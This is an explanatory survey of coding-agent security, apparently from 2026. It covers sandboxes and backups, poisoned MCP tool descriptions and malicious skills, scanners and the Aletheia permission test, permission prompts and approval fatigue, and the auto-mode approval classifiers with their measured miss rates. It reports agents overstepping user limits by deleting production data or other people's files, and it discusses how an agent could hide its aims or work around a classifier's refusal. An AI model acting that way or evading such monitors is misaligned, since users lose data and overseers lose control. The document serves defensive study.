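A sandbox can hold back file changes until someone accepts them. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock uses copy-on-write, recording an agent's changes separately and leaving the original files alone. When the run ends, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the shop's agent deleted half the project during the migration, the developer could discard those changes and start again.

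*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* points out that Docker containers need extra tools to roll a running session back to an earlier state. The paper also describes how a package installation can fail halfway and leave a mixture of old and new files. Undoing the last file edit would not repair that, so a useful rollback has to restore everything the command changed.

Cowork has a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This prevents accidental deletion, but the agent may still be able to replace a file's contents with something useless.

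A sandbox can't roll back a remote database, so the shop needs backups. If it makes one every $T$ hours and a deletion is equally likely at any moment, it loses $T/2$ hours of orders on average and $T$ hours at worst. With nightly backups, the average is 12 hours and the maximum is 24. Restoring the data can also mean an outage, as it did at PocketOS.

Backups also need to be protected by credentials that the agent doesn't have. A copy under a separate account would have survived the clean-up command that also deleted DataTalks.Club's recovery snapshots. A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, also helps, but only if the agent cannot cancel the delay and somebody notices the deletion in time.

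## 2025 and 2026: checking the tools, skills and instruction files that agents load

The sandbox policy for the online shop limits the agent and the commands it runs. But agents also load material from elsewhere, mainly from MCP servers, skills and instruction files. Any of these can change an agent's behaviour even when the project's code is sound, because their text enters the same prompt as the developer's request. Some also include their own code.

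### From installation to use

Suppose the shop's developer adds an MCP server that lets the agent query databases. To install it, the developer usually adds a line naming a package to a configuration file. When the harness starts, it downloads the package if necessary and runs it. The server returns a list of its tools with a description of each, and the harness adds the descriptions to the prompt. The server then carries out any calls the model makes to those tools.

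*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that an MCP server on the developer's machine runs with the developer's credentials, network access and files. A malicious server can therefore read a private key without any request from the model. The agent's sandbox may not prevent this. Codex's sandbox, for example, doesn't cover tools from MCP servers. A server can also influence the model through tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions, such as an order to read a credential file before every query. A remote server can't directly access the developer's files, but any credentials the developer gives it are on a computer that somebody else controls.

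A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a skill, which describes a whole procedure and when to use it, from a tool, which performs one operation. The developer might copy in a skill for database migrations. If its short description seems relevant to a task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them with its own access. In Claude Code, a skill can also list tools that the agent may use without a permission prompt until the user's next message. The agent can still use other tools under the usual permissions, and the user's own rules against particular actions still apply.

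A developer who copies a repository also gets its instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which agents read for coding conventions and test commands. These files affect how an agent uses its existing access but don't grant it more. If the shop's file contained the line "reset the database before testing migrations", an agent following it could delete the production data, even if the person who wrote the line meant only the scratch database.

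In a large campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, to steal API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the count to 824. Jiang and colleagues put the count at nearly 1,200.

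### What developers have installed

In June 2026, the security vendor Snyk published data from developers' machines in *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk*. Snyk reported that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Of those, one in seven had at least one security finding, and one in twelve had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Snyk's summary doesn't define either level or give a figure for critical findings alone.

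Snyk (2026) sampled nearly 9,700 developer environments, so about 4,900 had a server, and about 410, or 4% of the whole sample, had a high or critical finding. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) describes these findings as exposure that existed before anyone attempted a specific attack, so they are not a count of break-ins. The sample may also differ from developers in general, and Snyk sells a product that addresses the problem. Its figures on skills come from a separate group of companies that were trying out that product, where 22.8% of developers had at least one skill.

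It is unclear how often servers contain poisoned tool descriptions. Snyk reports 392 confirmed prompt injections in tool descriptions, but it counted findings instead of servers, so one widely installed server could account for many of them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found tool poisoning on 47 of 414 running servers tested over the internet. Kraishan found none in the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, but searched only for a few obvious patterns, which disguised instructions would evade. The three studies also covered different servers.

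*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined configuration files in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of agent component, and the rest were collections of skills. The paper counted a setting as a security exposure if it left a package's version open or approved a broad range of commands in advance.

| Exposure | Setups affected | Example |
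|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | the harness can run whatever release is newest |
| Broad approval in the settings | 67 (2.5%) | the agent may run any Python program |
| Broad approval in a skill | 101 (3.8%) | the same, while the skill is in use |
| Any of these | 409 (15.4%) | |

Among the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration, 24.5% had a server without a fixed version.

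Kapner and colleagues warn that the exposures they found are not demonstrated exploits. They read the settings but didn't run them, so they don't know whether anyone used a given setup, whether a sandbox limited it, or whether the owner wanted the broad approval. Their corrections show how easily a scanner can overstate the danger. Their scanner first treated blanket approval of the file-search command find as approval to run anything, because find can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, the approval doesn't cover that use, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. A second program, written to check the scanner, had made the same mistake. An experimental check for credential leaks flagged six repositories, but none turned out to show a leak.

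The 15.4% rate also doesn't describe repositories in general, because the researchers searched mainly where people advertise agent tools and excluded repositories that had only instruction files.

### What each control can establish

In June 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, advised people to treat MCP servers like browser extensions. Companies now have six main controls for servers, and several also apply to skills and instruction files.

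| Control | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | which components are on a machine | whether they are safe |
| Approved registry | that someone accepted this component | whether it has changed since |
| Pinned version | that the harness runs the same release each time | whether that release is safe |
| Content scanning | that a file matches a suspicious pattern or worries a model | what the component will do in use |
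| Gateway between agent and tool | which calls passed through it | what a server does on its own |
| Permissions for each tool | which tools the model can use | what a permitted tool does once called |

An inventory has to cover every agent on a machine, since each can have its own configuration. Snyk found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments.

Approval goes out of date quickly. Kraishan examined the official registry's 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Half had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and the median time to their first change was less than a day. Among these, 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool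 definitions, and *MCP-38* (2026) notes that current MCP clients don't alert users when a definition changes. Reviewing only the servers that have changed before isn't enough, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days.

Some skill marketplaces have a related weakness because they link to GitHub repositories instead of storing copies. If an owner renames a GitHub account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put other files at the same address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven repositories open to this attack. They contained 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the old account names so that attackers could not take them.

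Pinning an earlier release protects a developer from a malicious new one, such as those in the Nx compromise. It also delays security fixes until someone updates the pin. Pinning a package doesn't pin its dependencies, so the developer needs a separate lock file for those. A developer who uses a remote server has no package to pin. Kraishan suggests that the harness remember the server's host and warn the user if it changes, but the operator could still change the code on the same host.

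### Why scanners disagree

Scanning skills for malicious content produces many false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a small language model added, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones.

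Their own system also caught 68 but flagged only five harmless skills. An agent tries out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, and the system records what the skill does and which dangerous steps the agent declined to take. A larger language model then weighs that record with the other evidence. The larger model makes the comparison with Cisco's scanner uneven, but a test within the system shows that the sandbox helped. Adding the sandbox record to the skill's files raised the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 63 and cut the number of harmless ones flagged from 21 to five. The sandbox could still miss a skill that does harm only on a particular date or in a particular project.

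Scanners also look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared three on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three flagged only 468. The marketplace's own automated review judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware in a skill's files, had flagged 150 of those. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which analyses what the instructions tell an agent to do, had flagged 14, though it flagged three-quarters of the skills that the review called merely suspicious. One skill that openly copies meeting notes using the user's login received SkillSpector's maximum risk score. The review reasonably passed it, because its users want it to do this.

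The surrounding project can help explain why a scanner flagged a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and had a model compare each skill with its repository's documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This percentage covers only flagged cases, so it doesn't estimate how many of all skills are malicious. The method also relies on the documentation, which an attacker can fake.

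### Gateways and permissions for each tool

A gateway is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers that can log calls and block those to unapproved servers. Snyk argues that a gateway can't determine whether a server is malicious or a skill contains hostile instructions. Snyk sells a competing approach, but it is right about this limit. For example, calls to a database server may pass through the gateway while the server separately reads files on the developer's machine. Instruction files never pass through the gateway because the agent reads them directly from the project.

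Permissions for each tool are more precise. If the shop's database server offers one tool for reading data and another for changing it, the developer can allow only the first. This restricts the model, but the server still has its own database password, and its "read" tool may be carelessly written. Giving the server a read-only database account is safer, as it was for the agent.

### Aletheia: testing whether a permission is necessary

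A scanner can find an upload command in an instruction file, but whether the upload belongs there depends on the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it belongs by taking permissions away. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function in a shopping-cart program. The repository's instruction file, which the paper calls a rule, contains a command to upload an archive to an outside server first.

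1. A language model translates the rule into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, to run a file-transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. Aletheia builds a sandbox with all three permissions and the basic access that renaming requires. The agent does the task there, with the rule in place.
3. Aletheia restores the project and removes one permission, such as the connection. The agent gets the same task and the same rule, including the instruction it can no longer carry out.
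4. The same tests check both results. They cover only the renaming, so a rule can't make its own upload count as part of success.
5. Aletheia puts the permission back, removes the next one and repeats the comparison. A rule with $n$ permissions therefore needs $n+1$ runs.

Let $Y$ be the program the agent produces with every permission and $Y^{-p}$ the program it produces without permission $p$. Let $\mathcal{A}(C)$ and $\mathcal{A}(C^{-p})$ be the sets of operations that the two sandboxes allow. Then $p$ is unnecessary if

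$$\mathrm{Pass}(Y) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \;\wedge\; \mathcal{A}(C^{-p}) \subsetneq \mathcal{A}(C)$$

Aletheia counts a permission as unnecessary only if both programs pass the tests and removing the permission reduced the agent's access. The second condition rules out cases where Aletheia removes permission to read one file, but the agent can still read it because another permission covers the whole folder. If any permission is unnecessary, Aletheia flags the rule as suspicious.

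A failed run doesn't prove that the task needed the permission, because the agent may have failed for another reason. A developer also can't safely remove all the permissions that Aletheia marks as unnecessary at once. If two editing tools can each do the renaming, the agent can manage without either one, but it still needs the other.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack rules in the test and three of the 85 benign ones (3.5%). Checking a benign rule took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Shi and colleagues didn't measure time or cost for the attack rules, and those that request more permissions could take longer.

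The test set only partly represents real repositories. Eighty of the 85 benign rules came from real GitHub projects, but the sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. All the attacks came from one earlier collection, AIShellJack, so nobody wrote them to evade Aletheia.

The choice of task matters more. Shi and colleagues tested every rule on the same small Python renaming job, with one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires very little access, so almost any request for more will look unnecessary. Instructions for publishing a release, for example, would look unnecessary during a renaming, even though the team needs them on release day. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing each rule on the tasks it is meant for. That would be fairer to benign rules but might make attacks harder to detect, because those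 tasks need more access.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than they probably are in practice. They made up 79% of the rules, while ClawHub's review classified only 0.3% of its skills as malicious. Skills aren't instruction files, but if the same share of 10,000 rules were malicious, Aletheia would flag all 31 malicious rules and about 350 harmless ones at the measured rates. A person would have to review about eleven false alarms for every attack.

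An agent can follow some harmful instructions without extra permission. A rule could tell the shop's agent to paste customers' addresses straight into database commands, and the agent could comply using only the access it needs to edit the migration. There would be no extra permission for Aletheia to remove, so a code scanner or a reviewer would still have to find the flaw.

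## 2026: approval moves from people to classifiers

Companies can check servers and skills before an agent uses them, but each risky tool call still needs a decision while the agent works. Until 2026, developers made most of these decisions. Claude Code's original default, now named Manual mode, pauses for the developer's permission before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.

### Prompts and rules

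A permission prompt shows the proposed action and a few possible answers. In an example from Anthropic, the agent requests permission to run the project's tests. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and all later commands that begin the same way, switch to automatic approval, or refuse.

When a developer approves all the later commands, Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. Developers can also write rules by hand. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

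The online shop's developer could have set rules that allowed the test suite and denied the migration tool's reset command. The harness enforces these rules whatever the model outputs, so the deny rule would have stopped the reset in its usual form. But such rules have the same weakness as other lists of forbidden commands, and Anthropic warns that they are not a security boundary around a program. The developer must also anticipate the dangerous command.

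### Why people stop reading prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If ten calls in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all calls. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. That gap doesn't prove fatigue either, because people reject plans for being unhelpful as well as unsafe.

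Studies of individual behaviour are more convincing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people, of whom three read permission prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate for these rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell. Reviewing code differs from answering prompts, but both require sustained attention.

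Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that developers have to judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was on in 80 of these, and the prompt didn't make the command's effect on files clear in 31, with some reports in both groups.

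Many people switch off permission prompts. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with no permission checks, according to Anthropic. People who do this may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### How auto mode decides

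In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a mode with an approval classifier, a second model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person.

Many calls never reach the classifier. The user's own rules apply first, although auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, since developers can undo such edits through version control. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

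The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user has already agreed. Removing the results keeps hostile instructions in files and web pages away from the classifier. The agent still reads those results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning if they appear to contain a prompt injection.

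In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. For a command that could discard unsaved work, its input also shows whether the repository contains any.

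The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Calls that pass run immediately. Flagged calls go to the second stage, which reads the same input, reasons through it and makes the final decision. Most calls need only the quick check, which keeps the cost down.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production migrations and mass deletion of cloud storage unless the user has clearly authorised them. It also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". Replit's code freeze was a limit of this kind, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Auto mode adds an outside check, but the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

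When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that point, since they have no user to ask, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

The shop's reset would be hard to classify correctly because the classifier would receive the request to fix a test and the command to reset a database, but not the contents of the configuration file that points to production. It might still block the reset, because the current rules cover destroying stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The same rule could also block a harmless reset of the scratch database.

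In April, OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar system for Codex. It reviews only actions that need to leave Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

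### What the first error rates mean

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of tool calls: 10,000 real calls from its employees' work, 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic data thefts.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
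| 52 overeager actions | dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

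The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, which is too few for a precise estimate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the Wilson method's 95% interval contains every possible true rate $p$ that satisfies

$$\lvert \hat p - p \rvert \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This range accounts only for chance. The sample contains only actions that somebody noticed, all from one company, so the classifier may do better or worse on other actions.

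The earlier example of 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous, used invented rates. With these rates instead, auto mode would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls (a 0.4% false-positive rate). It would block about eight of the dangerous calls and let about two through (a 17% miss rate), so only about one block in six would be correct. The first stage alone would let through fewer than one dangerous call on average but would block about 850 harmless ones.

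Forty false alarms are tolerable because each usually costs the agent only another attempt. The two misses matter more. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous call gets through is

$$1-0.83^{10}\approx 0.84$$

These results depend heavily on the assumption of ten dangerous calls. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be correct, and the chance of a miss would be 17%.

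### The evidence for making it the default

Starting on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. By late November, it was the default on every plan for interactive work in the terminal and Visual Studio Code.

The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run that command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither did.

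| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having them check its approvals would have added little protection. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous.

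The testers worked in an environment built for the study, though, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Developers might be more careful with their own production database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual.

The commands may also have favoured the classifier, because an obviously dangerous command that replaces a routine one is easy to recognise as outside the user's request. Real overeager actions look more like reasonable attempts to finish the task. The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore needs false-positive rates for both people and the classifier.

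Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use in May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested that harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect different people or tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

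Outside companies ran further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of that resistance came from the models.

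Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, and Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Both figures help Anthropic sell the product. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

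### Requests that leave their limits unstated

The first independent evaluation, in April, had been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, many of them deliberately vague, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale branches. The permitted targets sat beside similar ones that it was supposed to leave alone.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. These figures include 93 file edits that auto mode exempts from review by design. For the 160 actions the classifier judged, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-positive rate was 31.9%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

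Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to make the limits of the user's permission unclear, so they say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They tested one model, Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks. Claude Code's approval system missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Each system judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

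The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that weren't in the user's request or any earlier tool result. One user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the approval system let it delete another person's files. When the researchers added that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the system blocked the same action.

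The high miss rates may partly reflect limits that were missing from the requests. Ji and colleagues say their labels mechanically apply the limits in the request, but Yang and colleagues found that the requests often left those limits out, and an approver can't reliably enforce a rule it has never received. But deleting a colleague's files is still harmful, and a careful person might have asked whose files the user meant.

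Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For the shop, a comparable sentence would be "change only the scratch database". With the added sentence, miss rates on the 132 actions affected by missing rules fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

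The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and the study doesn't show how well a partial statement works.

Stronger models weren't reliably better classifiers. Misses rose slightly when Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger classifiers. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's classifier, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 of 224 harmless actions. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better classifiers in OpenAI's own tests.

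### Judging a command by its consequences

A classifier can't determine what a command will do from the request, even a clear one. The same build command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents CAPER, a system that runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep its effects.

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container where the agent works.
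2. It runs the command there without network access and records the files it reads or changes and the connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. CAPER reduces the record to a short report, typically about 1 KB instead of more than 60 KB.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

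In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a careless approach can cause harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which the requested program also damages a file, and 102 harmless versions with the same request and command.

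| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the auto mode row, the classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's usual service. CAPER inside Claude Code used the same two models, so comparing it with auto mode isolates the approval method fairly well. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring, but CAPER had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring too.

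Observing a command's effects, rather than predicting them, mainly reduced false alarms. In another test, a model predicted each command's effects from the code it could read. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the observed effects.

However, agents safely completed fewer SABER tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%). The snapshot covers only the container, so CAPER can't undo a change to a remote service. For the shop's reset, the report would show an attempted connection to the production server, useful evidence that auto mode lacks. But CAPER couldn't try the reset on the real database and then undo it.

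### Objections to one model judging another

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and connections. Tests by Yang and colleagues support the point about unpredictability. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

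Trębacz and colleagues accept that Auto-review can't guarantee security. They argue for it because a model, unlike a fixed rule, can consider what the user wanted. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting anything outside the project, but it can't tell whether the user intended the deletions it allows. A classifier is therefore a reasonable addition to a sandbox, but a poor replacement for one because it can't guarantee security.

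Another worry is that two similar models will make the same mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the models have different jobs. The agent has to finish the task and may try to get around a refusal, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Even with different jobs, both models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and the results on unstated limits suggest that this happens often.

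A classifier might also fail against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues concede that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Anthropic says its classifier judges actions, so it can still catch a dangerous one even if the agent hides its reasoning. Both companies regard monitoring the agent's written reasoning as a separate, complementary check.

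Whether a classifier makes people safer depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off every approval prompt, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed each action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each tool call himself.

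That advice depends on people reading the prompts, and even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

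## April to November 2026: a product category gets a name

Sandboxes, permission rules and approval classifiers mostly come with the agent. In 2026, security companies began selling similar controls as separate products, usually alongside the code scanners they already sold. Analysts soon named the combination, and counted and ranked the companies selling it.

### From a press release to a ranking

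Cycode used the name before Forrester did, announcing an "Agentic Development Security Platform" on 23 March 2026 (Cycode, 2026). The platform discovers which AI tools developers use and has guardrails that monitor agents, prompts and code. It also includes Maestro, which coordinates AI agents as they find, rank and fix vulnerabilities. In May, Cycode put discovery tools and guardrails on general sale as Agentic Development Lifecycle Security, according to Mitchell (2026).

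On 2 April, Forrester's *Agentic Development Security* used the phrase as the name of a whole field. In it, the analyst Janet Worthington argued that most security tools could now find flaws, but far fewer could identify which ones mattered. Worthington called the field a new paradigm, "not a single product category or a rebranding of existing tools", and said no vendor yet delivered all of it. Some vendors were good at analysing code, others at checking the software supply chain, and others at monitoring or governance.

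By 1 June, Forrester was treating agentic development security as a product category after all. Its landscape report, which gives an overview of the market, covered 35 vendors, according to Stiefel (2026) in *Endor Labs Recognized in the Forrester Agentic Development Security Tools Landscape*. On 23 June, Snyk announced Evo Agentic Development Security, with general release planned for 29 June. On 4 November, Endor Labs (2026) announced that it was a Leader in the Forrester Wave for these tools, which ranks selected vendors.

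Snyk's products also expanded from checking code to checking what agents do. Snyk employees Tanzer and Arpino (2026) explain in their talk *Agentic Development Security* that the company first offered agents an MCP server that scanned code. Customers then told Snyk they were also worried about what agents connected to and did. Snyk bought Invariant Labs, an AI security start-up, and afterwards investigated the components that agents load. In February 2026 it published an audit of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces. The audit found critical problems in 534 skills (13.4%) and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

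### What the category covers

Jung (2026), in *Apiiro Recognized in The Forrester Agentic Development Security Tools Landscape*, quotes Forrester's definition of the market as tools that "prevent, detect, prioritize, and remediate security flaws" in AI-powered development and continuously report on the security of code, workflows and finished applications. The definition fits the online shop's line of code that was open to injection better than its deleted database, because the reset command that deleted the database was not a flaw in the shop's software.

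Forrester's April list of capabilities is broader. The table groups those capabilities by Snyk's division of the field into what agents use, what they do and what they generate.

| Capability | Mainly governs |
|---|---|
| Analysis of code and dependencies that judges whether an attacker could exploit a flaw | what agents generate |
| Guardrails that guide agents and keep unsafe instructions from running | what agents generate and do |
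| Ranking of findings by exposure and business impact | what agents generate |
| Automatic fixes that preserve how the software works | what agents generate |
| Tests of running applications | what agents generate |
| Checks between stages of development, enforced by AI agents | what agents generate |
| Protection of the supply chain, including MCP servers, skills, extensions and pipelines | what agents use |
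| Governance, reporting and risk analysis | all three |

Five of the eight capabilities mainly concern code or the application built from it. Only the guardrails deal directly with an agent's actions. A vendor could therefore offer most of the eight without offering anything that would stop the shop's reset.

Forrester expected the tools to expand in three ways, according to Stiefel. Vendors would block suspicious downloads, including packages, models, MCP servers and skills. They would map each agent to its permissions and data, and compare its behaviour with what the user and the company intended. They would also produce inventories of AI components for legal and compliance purposes. Checking behaviour against intent would bring the tools closer to addressing overeager actions, though the tests of approval classifiers show that users' requests often leave their intent unstated.

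By 5 November, Worthington was putting more emphasis on what agents do. Forrester said securing the generated code was "only part of the job", because agents also choose dependencies, call tools and carry out tasks.

### Where a control can act

A product's position limits what it can stop. The last two columns of the table show what a product in each position could do about the online shop's two failures: the code that pastes a customer's address into a database command, and the reset of the production database.

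| Position | What it can observe | What it can block | Pasted address | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor plug-in | code in the editor | little, since it mostly warns | can flag it | misses it |
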